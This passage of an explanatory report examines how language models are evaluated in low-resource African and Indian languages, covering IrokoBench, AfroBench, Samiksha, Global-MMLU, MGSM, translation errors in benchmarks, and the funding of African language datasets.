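The team also ran software that estimates translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Most sentences scored between 0.7 and 1 in about 13 of the language pairs, but the average was only around 0.5 for Lingala, Twi and Wolof. The software's model had not been trained on those three languages, which are among those with the least text, so the low scores are weak evidence that the translations are poor.

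A model gets credit for choosing the right option or, in mathematics, for producing exactly the right number. The team tried five differently worded prompts with each model and reported the best result, which favours models that are sensitive to wording. On the multiple-choice questions in African languages, GPT-4o scored 60.0 with its best prompt but averaged 54.8 over all five.

GPT-4o scored highest of the 16 models, averaging 59.0 in the African languages and 86.9 in English. Its scores varied widely among the African languages. In mathematics, it scored 78.8 in Swahili, close to its 84.0 in English, but 28.0 in Wolof and 8.8 in Ewe.

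One result suggests an error in the test. On the sentence pairs, where guessing gives about 33%, GPT-4o scored 32.7 in Lingala, and four other models scored between 32.0 and 33.5. Translating the Lingala sentences into English beforehand made no difference. Yet GPT-4o scored 61.0 on the Lingala multiple-choice questions, so it clearly understood some Lingala. The most likely explanation is faulty data, such as sentences paired with the wrong labels.

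Adelani and colleagues also ran the whole test in machine-translated English, which helps to separate poor reasoning from poor understanding of the language. In mathematics, the score of Google's Gemma 2 27B rose from 28.5 to 46.1, and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rose from 24.6 to 45.6. These models could evidently solve many of the problems but had trouble with the language. GPT-4o's score fell from 52.6 to 42.6, presumably because the translation introduced more mistakes than GPT-4o made when reading the original.

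IrokoBench is a community project, but its questions are translated. The team acknowledges that translated sentences can read unnaturally and that questions originally written in African languages would have been better. Translation does give every language the same questions, which makes scores easier to compare.

### Which tasks open the widest gap

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combines 22 datasets covering 15 tasks in 64 African languages. They include AfriQA, IrokoBench, a version of MasakhaNER and the hate speech dataset AfriHate. Only one dataset is new, which tests whether models can restore the accents and tone marks that change the meaning of words in languages such as Yoruba.

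The team compared chatbots with much smaller models trained on a single task. Where training data existed, the small models scored about 11.5 points higher on average. In named entity recognition, a small model scored 84.6 and GPT-4o scored 40.7. Part of this gap may have little to do with language, because the chatbots had to list the names in a set format, and two of them scored zero. Still, the results suggest that a few thousand labelled sentences can be more useful to speakers of a language than access to a much larger general-purpose model.

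The full benchmark is expensive to run, so the team also made AfroBench-Lite, which covers 14 languages. The table shows the results Azime and colleagues report for two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African average | GPT-4.1 gap | Gemma 3 27B gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 | 24.4 |
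| Sorting text by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 | 13.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 | 31.0 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 | 29.8 |
| Natural language inference | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 | 14.3 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 | 40.1 |
| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 25.8 | 35.8 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 26.9 |

Gemma 3 27B averaged 79.5 in English, nearly as high as GPT-4.1, but only 52.6 in the African languages. An English benchmark would make the two models look almost equal. This matters because organisations with little money often prefer open models, which they can run on their own machines.

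The gap is widest for translation and mathematics in both models. For GPT-4.1, it is small for sorting text by topic, one of the few tasks for which many small languages have a test. If Zulu had only that test, GPT-4.1 would seem to handle Zulu almost as well as English.

The inference gap is probably a little too wide because AfroBench-Lite includes the Lingala sentence pairs. If GPT-4.1 also scored about 33 on them, leaving them out would raise its African average on that task by two to three points. The translation gap is also approximate, since the score counts overlapping characters and words, and word structure varies between languages.

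### Whether the gap has narrowed

Newer models have improved in African languages, but their gap with English is harder to track. Gemma 2 27B, from 2024, averaged 43.5 in the African languages and 80.6 in English. Its successor gained nine points in the African languages and lost one in English, so the gap shrank from 37 points to 27.

The gap between the English and African averages shrank from 19 points with GPT-4o to 14 with GPT-4.1, mainly because the English average fell by four points, while the African average rose by only one. Most of the English decline came from multiple-choice knowledge questions, where the score dropped from 88.0 to 71.4. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at them. Different people ran the two models, and a change in how they collected the answers could easily produce such a drop. Llama 4 scored only 11.2 on the same English questions, where random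 guessing would give 25, so some of its answers were probably not registered. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

More recent scores are available for Sahara, another collection of public datasets in African languages. *Where Are We?*, by Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, introduced it, and UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia, keeps its leaderboard. GPT-4.1 scores 36.0, GPT-5 50.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 55.7. Each figure is an average of four component scores. Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-4.1 by 28 and 39 points on two of the components, but by only five and seven on the other two.

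Newer models from the same company don't always score higher. GPT-5.1 scores slightly below GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores almost four points below Claude Sonnet 4. The leaderboard has no English scores, so it can show progress in African languages but not whether they are catching up with English. Its newest models date from late 2025. It is therefore unclear whether the gap has narrowed among the leading models of late 2026, though the rise in scores since GPT-4.1 makes further gains in the African languages likely.

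### Web text and test scores

An obvious explanation for the differences between languages is the amount of text available for training. Ojo and colleagues found that Swahili, with about 2.4 gigabytes of web text in one large collection, had the best scores in AfroBench-Lite, and Wolof, with 5 megabytes, had the worst. The correlations from Azime and colleagues, 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation, point the same way. They are rank correlations, which compare the order of the languages by amount of text with their order by score:

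ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a language's two ranks and n is the number of languages. The result is 1 if the two orders match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

With only 14 languages, a single one can change the correlation substantially. If the two rankings matched perfectly and one language then moved from the top of the score ranking to the bottom, with the others each moving up one place, the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.60. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the translation correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. The interval for topic classification is roughly 0.55 to 0.95, which excludes a weak relationship.

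The 14 languages are also not independent. Eight are Bantu languages, and a model trained on a lot of Swahili may do better in related languages regardless of their share of web text. The link between the amount of text and performance is plausible and fits what is known about how models learn, but results from these 14 languages can't show how much a given amount of extra text would help.

### Samiksha and everyday questions in India

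The African tests mostly have one right answer for each question. Samiksha, an Indian project, instead has speakers judge full replies to the kind of questions people ask chatbots. Three organisations ran it: Karya, which pays people in India for data work, Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which promotes public involvement in AI. Their technical report, *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, gives totals of 23,785 questions in 11 languages and about 150,000 human assessments. The announcement in CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives more than 25,000 questions and more than 100,000 assessments, and mentions six subject areas where the report has four.

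The researchers first interviewed 14 civil society organisations that work on health, law, education or finance, seven of which had already launched chatbots. The interviews produced a list of topics for each area and a set of criteria for good answers. Karya's workers, all native speakers, then wrote questions they would ask in real life, and reviewers rejected any that sounded like exam questions. One Kannada speaker with diabetes wanted to control it without tablets, and a Bengali speaker asked how to report a burglary.

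The 11 languages are Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Indian English. Workers rated 14 models' replies from 1 to 3 on content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge. The overall score is the average of the four ratings.

Speakers noticed problems that a multiple-choice test could not have revealed. Some replies to Bengali questions recommended Bangladeshi payment services or cited Bangladeshi labour law, as if the user lived in Bangladesh. A Gujarati reply translated English idioms such as "stepping stone" word for word. A Kannada reply about crop insurance described its benefits without mentioning any Indian government scheme or how a farmer could apply. The best and worst models also differed most on the criterion of local knowledge.

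Some of these failures are partly due to the test itself. The prompts did not specify where the user lived, and Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh. Bhat and colleagues accept this and suggest that a good reply would have included a question about the user's location.

The ranking also depends heavily on the rating method. GPT-5 came last of the 14 models when workers rated one reply at a time, but second when they chose the better of two replies shown side by side. The scoring rules may explain part of this. A reply with two or more faults in content gets the lowest mark, however minor the faults are, and excessive length counts as a fault. GPT-5's replies tended to be long and full of jargon, which would lower its individual ratings, but a long reply can still be more useful than the one beside it.

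Nobody systematically checked whether the replies were true, which also limits the results. In a pilot study, workers who weren't doctors or lawyers had found factual accuracy hard to judge, so the researchers instead asked workers how much they would trust a reply. A worker who would want an expert to check the reply gives it the lowest mark. Wanting that check is often sensible for medical advice, which may be one reason health had the lowest average of the four areas.

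Samiksha's scores are not directly comparable across languages, because each language has its own questions and raters. The averages of 2.65 in Hindi and 2.61 in Indian English therefore don't show that the models are better in Hindi. IrokoBench uses the same questions in every language, so it is more suitable for measuring gaps between languages, while Samiksha is better for showing what goes wrong in a particular one.

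According to CIP, groups in Brazil and Uganda have expressed interest in the method, and a small version run in Sri Lanka found major gaps in how models perform there.

### Regional scores from shared tests

For Southeast Asia and the Americas, broad comparisons still tend to rely on tests that cover the whole world. Azime and colleagues reproduce regional averages for GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, three models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the lowest and highest of the three scores for each region.

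| Region | Sorting text by topic | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 59.9–74.9 | 60.6–77.0 |
| Americas and Oceania | 69.5–82.9 | 62.3–80.7 |
| Southeast Asia | 75.8–84.5 | 75.5–81.7 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 85.1–88.2 | 87.2–92.6 |

Models score lowest on average in African languages, but scores for the indigenous languages of the Americas and the smaller languages of Southeast Asia may be much lower than their regional averages suggest. Both tests are built on FLORES-200, so their passages are the same in every language. The same translation dataset was used to choose the African languages in the readiness ranking. The shared passages make it possible to compare Africa with Southeast Asia, which Samiksha can't do, but the tests would not detect a model giving an Indian user advice meant for Bangladesh.

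### Small tests and small teams

Tests built by communities are usually small. On a test of 250 mathematics problems, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about six points either way. IrokoBench has 100 questions on each subject, which raises the margin to nearly ten points. An average over 14 languages is more precise, but it does not show how well a model works in a single language such as Oromo. One reading test in AfroBench has only 80 to 190 questions per language, and MasakhaNER's test for Luo has 185 sentences.

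Coverage is uneven too. Of the 64 languages in AfroBench, 60% appear in fewer than five of its datasets, so its overall averages for those languages are based on a few tasks. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie et al., 2025) reviewed the datasets behind models designed for African languages and found that classification was again the most common task. It also counted 23 scripts in active use in Africa, but the models it reviewed supported only Latin, Arabic and Ge'ez, the script used for Amharic.

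The number of annotators also varies by language. Six people annotated the Igbo and Swahili parts of MasakhaNER, but only two worked on Kinyarwanda, Luo or Wolof. Two annotators may share a dialect or spelling convention, and a model that follows a different one would then lose points. Masakhane's openness makes such teams possible, but it also means that a language gets a test when someone who speaks it has time to join.

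Nearly all of these tests use written text. *AfriVox* (2026) instead tested speech models on African languages and accents. It found large differences in quality, even among languages the models officially support, and problems with unscripted speech.

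## Translated tests, Aya and Global-MMLU

Building a test from scratch takes months of work by speakers of each language. Translating an English test is much cheaper because the questions and answer key already exist. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages. The projected cost was about $97 for some 23,000 translated items, or less than half a cent each. Low cost probably explains why translations make up more than half of the dataset-language pairs that Uppadhyay and colleagues counted.

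The English answer key only works if the translated question still means the same thing, and often it doesn't.

### How translation changes a question

Some faults in translated tests are mechanical. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) audited EU20, a suite of five English tests they had translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. In HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text, 327 of the 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language.

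Other faults change the meaning. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked the errors in 225 EU20 items in nine languages. A Danish science question referred to a car's stopping time instead of its stopping distance. A Slovenian mathematics problem used metres where the English used feet, which made the expected answer wrong. In a French ethics question, the option "Wrong" was translated as "Faux", which means factually incorrect. In each case, a model answered the question correctly in English but incorrectly in translation.

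The team found that translation errors were associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in accuracy, after allowing for flaws in the English originals. Removing the estimated effect of these errors changed the models' scores but mostly not their ranking. A mistranslated test can therefore still show which of two models is better in Danish, but it exaggerates how far both fall below their English scores.

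These are European languages with good translation software. Results can be far worse in a smaller language. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), speakers of Icelandic, a class 2 language in the scheme of Joshi and colleagues, labeled samples from tests used for the language. The paper reports that only 20% of the items in a machine-translated version of ARC, a science test, were free of faults. Tests that people had translated, adapted or checked did better.

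Paying for human translators does not guarantee good text either. OpenAI says professional translators produced its MMMLU, a translation of a well-known English-language knowledge test into 14 languages. Hindi speakers who worked on *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) thought its Hindi read like old machine translation and was ungrammatical in places. They compared three versions of 50 questions without knowing which was which. A new translation by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 45% of the votes and Gemini's edit of the OpenAI version won 38%, which leaves at most 17% for the original. The sample is small and the voters were the study's co-authors, but the result is a reason to check "human-translated" data before relying on it.

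### Errors in a mathematics test

MGSM shows how much such errors can matter. This set of 250 school mathematics problems, in which Uppadhyay and colleagues found signs of contamination, was translated into ten languages by professionals, and many developers report scores on it. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 97.6 in English but only 80.0 in French, lower than in Swahili. French is one of the best-resourced languages, so the Google team suspected that the test was at fault.

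They found two causes. Some translations were wrong. In German, for example, "round to the nearest dollar" became "round up", and a question about girls who were not in the scouts lost its "not". The scoring software also misread some correct answers. French writers may put a full stop in 2.000 where English has a comma, and the software read this as two. Some models answered Bengali questions in Bengali numerals, which the software did not recognise. Improving how the software read numbers raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4.

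The table shows how many points each model scored below its own English result, before and after the corrections.

| Model | French | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 → 1.2 | 2.4 → 1.2 | 5.2 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 → −0.4 | 5.6 → 1.2 | 5.2 → 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 → 2.0 | 12.0 → 8.4 | 12.8 → 6.4 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 13.2 → 2.0 | 22.0 → 18.4 | 9.2 → 1.6 |

Peter and colleagues' conclusion that the language gap mostly disappears holds for the strongest models, but the two smaller open models in the table still do noticeably worse in Swahili.

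The correction method may also make the remaining gaps look too small. The team looked for errors in questions that most strong models got wrong, then had Gemini retranslate each one until models could solve it. This would miss a mistranslation that made a problem easier.

### Leaked questions in every language

If a test leaks into training data, the leak can affect every translation of it. A model that saw an English question and its answer during training may recognise the question in Hindi or Swahili and recall the answer without working it out. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yao and colleagues showing that contamination in one language can carry over to another. A native-authored test in Swahili can leak too, but the leak would not affect a separately written test in Hindi.

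Contamination could also distort comparisons between languages. A model presumably recognises a leaked question more easily in a language it handles well, so the leak would raise its French score more than its Wolof score and exaggerate the gap between them. Nobody seems to have measured this for low-resource languages.

### The Aya project

Aya was the largest volunteer effort to produce text for multilingual models. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, named it after the Twi word for fern. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered over a year. Anyone fluent in a language could join, and almost half of the participants used a phone. They wrote requests with good answers, edited existing examples and rated each other's work. The Telugu volunteers added all the *Sathakams* they could find, which are poems in a traditional genre taught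 in schools.

The project produced three main resources:

- The Aya Dataset has 204,114 requests with answers, which volunteers wrote or edited in 65 languages.
- The Aya Collection has 513 million examples in 114 languages. It consists almost entirely of existing datasets that the team fitted into templates or translated by machine.
- The Aya model follows instructions in 101 languages, 51 of which the team counts as lower-resourced.

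The number 101 comes from mT5, an older Google model that covers that many languages. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, trained mT5 further on 203 million examples. Only about 200,000 of these, or 0.1%, came from the Aya Dataset, though the team could give some sources more weight. In seven languages, people preferred the new model's answers to those of a comparable earlier model 75% of the time. The team also gave the new model some safety training in several languages.

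Participation varied widely between languages. Malagasy has 14,597 examples in the dataset and Kurdish has 79. One person contributed all the Zulu examples, and another contributed all the Sindhi ones. Some of the original 101 languages were left out because they had too few volunteers, and Wolof was added because it had enough.

Aya was mainly a training project. The team set aside 1,750 of the volunteers' examples for testing, less than 1% of the dataset. There are 250 in each of seven languages, of which only Telugu and Yoruba are low-resource. To cover more languages, the team picked 200 English requests from another dataset, trying to avoid any that depended on local knowledge, and machine-translated them into 101 languages.

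These requests can lose their meaning in translation. One asks which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". A bleak is a small freshwater fish, but the Spanish translation offered a choice between "discouraged" and "tired". Professional editors corrected the requests in six languages, none of them low-resource, and Singh, Vargus and colleagues warn that results from the uncorrected versions may be misleading where translation is poor. The requests also have no single right answer, so a person or an automated judge has to grade every reply.

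Cohere's later Aya models cover fewer languages. Aya Expanse, from 2024, officially supports 23, and none of them is native to sub-Saharan Africa.

### MMLU in 42 languages

Cohere's main contribution to testing is Global-MMLU. It is based on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English test from 2020 with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. MMLU became a standard measure of what models know, and developers who wanted a multilingual score usually translated the questions by machine.

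In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the translations and find out how much of the test depends on local knowledge. They translated all the questions with Google Translate, partly because models tend to favour text they generated, so a chatbot's translation might give that chatbot an advantage. Paid professionals then edited the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers edited 11 others. For ten more languages, the team used OpenAI's MMMLU. The remaining 16 have only the Google translation.

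The table sorts the 41 translated languages by the team's own resource groups.

| Resource group | Professional translators or editors | Volunteer editors | Machine translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (17 languages) | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Medium (11) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Low (13) | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Hausa, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Malagasy, Nepali, Nyanja, Shona and Somali are among the languages most in need of human attention, but they have only machine translations. Swahili and Yoruba have professional translations because OpenAI had paid for them.

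Even the edited versions are mostly machine translation. A language qualified for the volunteer group with as few as 50 human-translated questions. On average, volunteers edited 362 questions per language (under 3% of the test) and paid professionals edited 789 (under 6%). Editors approved some of the other translations unchanged but never checked many of the rest. Translating questions and answer options separately can also leave them grammatically mismatched. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) points to this problem in the Ukrainian version of a benchmark that, from its description, appears to be Global-MMLU.

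A smaller version, Global-MMLU Lite, avoids most of these problems. It has 400 questions per language and originally covered only English and 14 other languages for which people had translated or edited every question.

### Labelling questions as sensitive or neutral

To measure how much the test depends on local knowledge, the team drew 50 English questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. About 200 annotators judged whether answering correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. At least three people labeled each question, and a label counted if at least half of them applied it. The team called a question "culturally sensitive" if it had any of the three labels and "culturally agnostic" if it had none.

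The annotators found 792 sensitive questions, or 28% of the sample. Of the questions tied to a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African culture. Of those tied to a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. So roughly a quarter of the sample depended on Western knowledge. In the humanities, 68% of questions were sensitive, compared with about 3% in science, technology and mathematics.

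One sensitive question is about the key difference between American expansion before and after 1865. The correct answer is that later expansion was based on markets rather than territory. The other options are that it was based on territory rather than markets, that it was limited to Latin America, and that there was no difference. Answering correctly requires knowing that the US mainly took over land on its own continent until the end of the Civil War and then increasingly sought foreign markets. Even if the question were translated into flawless Yoruba, a model could understand every word and still fail because it had never learned this piece of American history, so a wrong answer would not be evidence of poor Yoruba.

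A neutral question describes a machine that should make ball bearings 1.25 centimetres wide. Each morning, workers measure the first 30, and an engineer adjusts the machine if their average width is below 1.23 or above 1.27. The hypothesis is that the true average is 1.25, and the model has to select the result of a Type II error, which is a failure to reject a false hypothesis. In this case, the machine is making bearings of the wrong size, but the 30 measured bearings happen to average between 1.23 and 1.27, so the engineer doesn't adjust it. The correct option is therefore that the machine keeps making bearings of the wrong size.

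Many languages have no settled term for a Type II error, even though the statistical reasoning is the same in every language. A model could fail a translated question about it because the translator had to invent a phrase that was not in the model's training data.

The 28% figure depends on a broad definition of "sensitive". Under their guidelines, annotators counted philosophical concepts, logical fallacies and imperial units as local knowledge. Every sampled question in the Moral Scenarios subject counted as sensitive, largely because the instructions in those questions refer to moral standards in the US. A narrower definition would give a lower figure, but the questions would still be overwhelmingly Western.

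### How the rankings changed

Singh, Romanou and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. In each language, they ranked the models on the full sample of 2,850 questions, then on the neutral and sensitive questions separately.

| Average per language | Neutral questions | Sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models that changed rank | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Total places moved | 3.7 | 7.3 |

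In Chinese, for instance, four models changed rank on the neutral questions and 12 did on the sensitive ones. The team concludes that a translated MMLU can distort rankings and recommends reporting scores on the two sets of questions separately.

Part of the difference comes from the sizes of the two subsets. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. A ranking based on the other 28% can differ more, and chance affects it more because it rests on fewer questions. A random 28% of the questions would also have produced more ranking changes than the remaining 72%.

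The sensitive and neutral questions also differ in subject. More than half of the sensitive questions come from the humanities, while 45% of the neutral ones are about science, technology or mathematics. A model that is better at history than at physics would therefore score higher on the sensitive questions, whatever it knew about other cultures. The scores show that this effect is strong. On the full sample, models did better on the sensitive questions, which seems odd if these are harder for models in most languages. On Global-MMLU Lite, which has equal numbers of both kinds and a more even mix of subjects, they did better on the neutral ones.

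The team reports that rankings still moved more on the sensitive half of the Lite version, particularly in low-resource languages. This is better evidence that culture affects rankings, but the comparison has only seven models and 200 questions of each kind. With 200 questions, a score can be off by about seven points either way, enough to reverse the order of two similar models. The evidence that MMLU contains a lot of American content is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this content changes which model ranks first.

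In French, models generally scored higher on the human translation of the sensitive questions than on the machine translation, but in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored significantly higher on the machine translation. Singh, Romanou and colleagues suggest that models learn low-resource languages largely from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated test resembles their training data. If so, Global-MMLU scores in Hausa or Somali may overstate how well a model understands what people actually write in those languages.

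This result covers only one language, and faults in the human version could also explain it, given the complaints about OpenAI's Hindi. But it fits earlier work by Choenni and colleagues, which found, according to Thellmann and colleagues, that machine-translated tests may overestimate models, especially in low-resource languages. Translation can therefore bias a score in either direction, because outright errors lower it and correct but unnatural phrasing may raise it.

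### Agreement with human preferences

Another way to judge a test is to see whether it ranks models as their users do. Wu and colleagues ran 30 models on eight multilingual tests and compared the results with the December 2024 Chatbot Arena rankings for Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. Chatbot Arena is a website where people choose the better of two anonymous replies. For Chinese, they added CMMLU, a test made of questions from Chinese exams. The table shows the rank correlation between each test and the users' preferences.

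| Test | Content | Origin | Chinese | All languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Mathematics | Professional translation | 0.86 | 0.71–0.86 |
| ARC | Science | Machine translation | 0.82 | 0.74–0.82 |
| CMMLU | Exam questions | Native-authored | 0.68 | Chinese only |
| Global-MMLU | 57 subjects | Mixed translation | 0.49 | 0.33–0.49 |
| MMLU | 57 subjects | Machine translation | 0.47 | 0.30–0.47 |
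| XQuAD | Questions on a passage | Professional translation | 0.11 | 0.11–0.30 |

The researchers emphasise the contrast between 0.68 for the localised test, CMMLU, and 0.47 for the translated MMLU, and conclude that translating English benchmarks is not enough. Their conclusion rests on one native-authored test in one language. With 30 models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.4 to 0.85 for CMMLU and 0.1 to 0.7 for the translated MMLU. Because the same models took both tests, the true difference is less uncertain than the overlap between these intervals suggests, but it could still be small.

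The content of a test seems to matter more than its origin. Science and mathematics tests had correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 in every language, compared with 0.11 to 0.30 for XQuAD. ARC results matched Chinese users' judgments better than results from the native-authored exam did, even though ARC was machine-translated. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language and so is less affected by translation. Chatbot Arena's users, many of whom ask programming questions, may also particularly value the skills that science and mathematics tests measure.

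Better translation made little difference. Global-MMLU's correlations were higher than those of the machine-translated MMLU in all five languages, but by less than 0.03. The largest gain was in Russian, where volunteers had edited only a small part of the test.

All five languages are major ones, so applying these results to Hausa or Quechua is an extrapolation. The advantage of local tests could be larger for such languages, because American exam questions are further from what their speakers need to know. It could also be smaller, because if most models can barely write a language, almost any test will rank them by how well they know the language, and users probably will too.

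### The case for parallel questions

Translated tests give every language the same questions, so their scores are easier to compare across languages than those of a native-authored project such as Samiksha. Al Sahili and colleagues make the same argument for safety tests, where a difference in refusal rates could otherwise just mean that the prompts were milder in some languages. Thellmann and colleagues argue that native tests in different European languages vary so much in scope and construction that they are of limited use for comparing languages.

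Parallel questions also make errors easier to find. Google's researchers traced the French problem in MGSM by seeing which questions the same models solved in English but failed in French. With a test written originally in French, they would have had no English results on the same questions to compare a low score with.

These advantages are greatest for skills that don't vary with place, such as arithmetic. A translated test can show whether a model calculates a dose of medicine as well in Bengali as in English. It is less useful for showing whether the model knows which medicines a clinic in Bangladesh is likely to stock, because the original English test has no question about that.

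### Newer translation methods

Recent methods put more effort into checking the output. In their October 2026 paper, Al Sahili and colleagues describe a process with four main steps:

1. A reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, proposed three sets of translation instructions with different priorities, such as preserving the structure or the purpose of a question.
2. The team tried each set with five cheaper models on 70 items in Thai and chose the combination that best balanced reliability and cost.
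3. The chosen model translated everything, while software checked for missing text, lost messages and similar faults.
4. In the two test sets drawn from chatbot conversations and jailbreak prompts, another model retranslated the failed items from the English.

A translation model may refuse to translate the harmful requests in a safety test. The team saw refusals, among other faults, in the Thai trial. In the two sets that needed repair, 978 of 6,820 translations failed at first, for various reasons, and retries reduced the failures to four. Silently dropping failed items could remove the most harmful prompts and make the test milder in some languages than in others.

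No bilingual person checked the results. Another model rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as keeping their meaning, but 1.2% of the audited items were still in English after passing the structural checks. Automatic checks can miss many translation errors. When Thellmann and colleagues compared five automatic systems with professional translators, the best, GPT-5.2, found only 44% of the passages the translators had marked as wrong. Some of the misses came from disagreement about where an error began and ended, so a model might still detect that a question was faulty. But the study covered European languages, and models are unlikely to detect errors better in Hausa.

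Human review still goes mainly to high-resource languages, which need it least. *BabelArena* (2026), a test of AI agents, had two human experts review every item in its seven high-resource languages but relied on an OpenAI model for its eight medium-resource and eight low-resource languages. Al Sahili and colleagues cover 11 languages, including Bengali and Thai but none native to sub-Saharan Africa.

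### Use by developers

Developers still commonly use translated tests to report multilingual ability. OpenAI described MMMLU in the documentation for its o1 model in 2024, and Meta and Cohere had also used translated versions of MMLU by then. According to Peter and colleagues, developers report MGSM results for models including Gemini, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Cohere says on its *Global MMLU* page that leading AI laboratories use the full test, but does not name them. The third version of Global-MMLU Lite covers 23 languages, of which Czech, Hungarian, Italian, Oriya, Slovak and Tajik were added most recently.

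These tests give developers little information about most low-resource languages. The 14 languages in OpenAI's test include Swahili and Yoruba but no other language native to sub-Saharan Africa, and a single average over all 14 would hide a poor result in either. Developers can use the full Global-MMLU to test a model in Igbo or Somali, but no speaker of either language checked those questions.

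## Who pays for the tests and what they cost

Speakers of Igbo or Somali could check the questions in Global-MMLU if somebody paid for their time. Money for work in low-resource languages usually comes from foundations, aid agencies or technology companies, few of which offer it. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) gives three examples of organisations that fund datasets and models for these languages: AI4D, which was funded by Canadian and Swedish aid; FairForward, a German development programme; and the Lacuna Fund.

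Grant databases, announcements and paper acknowledgements show who funded a project, but seldom how much of the money went to testing. The word "dataset" is also ambiguous, because researchers can use labelled text to train models, test them, or both.

### Money for data, models and services

Most of the grants on record for African languages do not pay for tests. In 2020, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the Swedish aid agency helped fund a competition for new datasets (*AI4D -- African Language Dataset Challenge*, 2020). The IDRC then founded the Lacuna Fund with the Rockefeller Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The fund's first awards for African languages drew more than 50 applications, according to Techawkng's *Lacuna Fund projects supporting NLP technologies across Africa set to receive funding* (2021). The winning projects included a spoken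 corpus of Igbo and datasets in Twi and Ga.

The sums have grown since then. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months, or about $1.5 million a year, for language models and tools. The Ford Foundation's *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2025) records $1 million for a cooperative of African start-ups that sell language services. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) reports that the Masakhane African Languages Hub invited proposals in January 2026 for datasets in 50 languages, with backing from Google.org, the IDRC, the Gates Foundation and the British foreign ministry.

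The Hub's next call, LINGUA Africa, had Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation as partners. More than 800 applications arrived from 64 countries, and in August 2026 the Hub announced 26 winners, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). That is a success rate of about 3%. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* suggested these maximum amounts, with room for exceptions:

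| Category | Cash | Computing credits |
|---|---|---|
| Creating data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Models, benchmarks and tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Applications in a field such as health or farming | $250,000 | $400,000 |

Benchmarks were therefore eligible, but no title on Microsoft's list of winners mentions a benchmark or safety. Ten of the 26 titles refer to health or medicine, and most of the rest describe speech and text collections, farming advice or legal help. The titles are only a rough guide to which projects include testing, since a team that builds a speech recogniser for Luganda-speaking doctors will need some way to test it. The Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants* says that some awards consist only of computing credits, which can't pay a translator.

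Five of the 26 projects include Chichewa (also called Nyanja), the same number as include Swahili, which has far more speakers. In June 2026, the World Bank also launched an initiative, with Gates Foundation support, specifically to bring Chichewa into AI models (Whitehead 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*). That aim suggests the initiative focuses more on training data than on tests.

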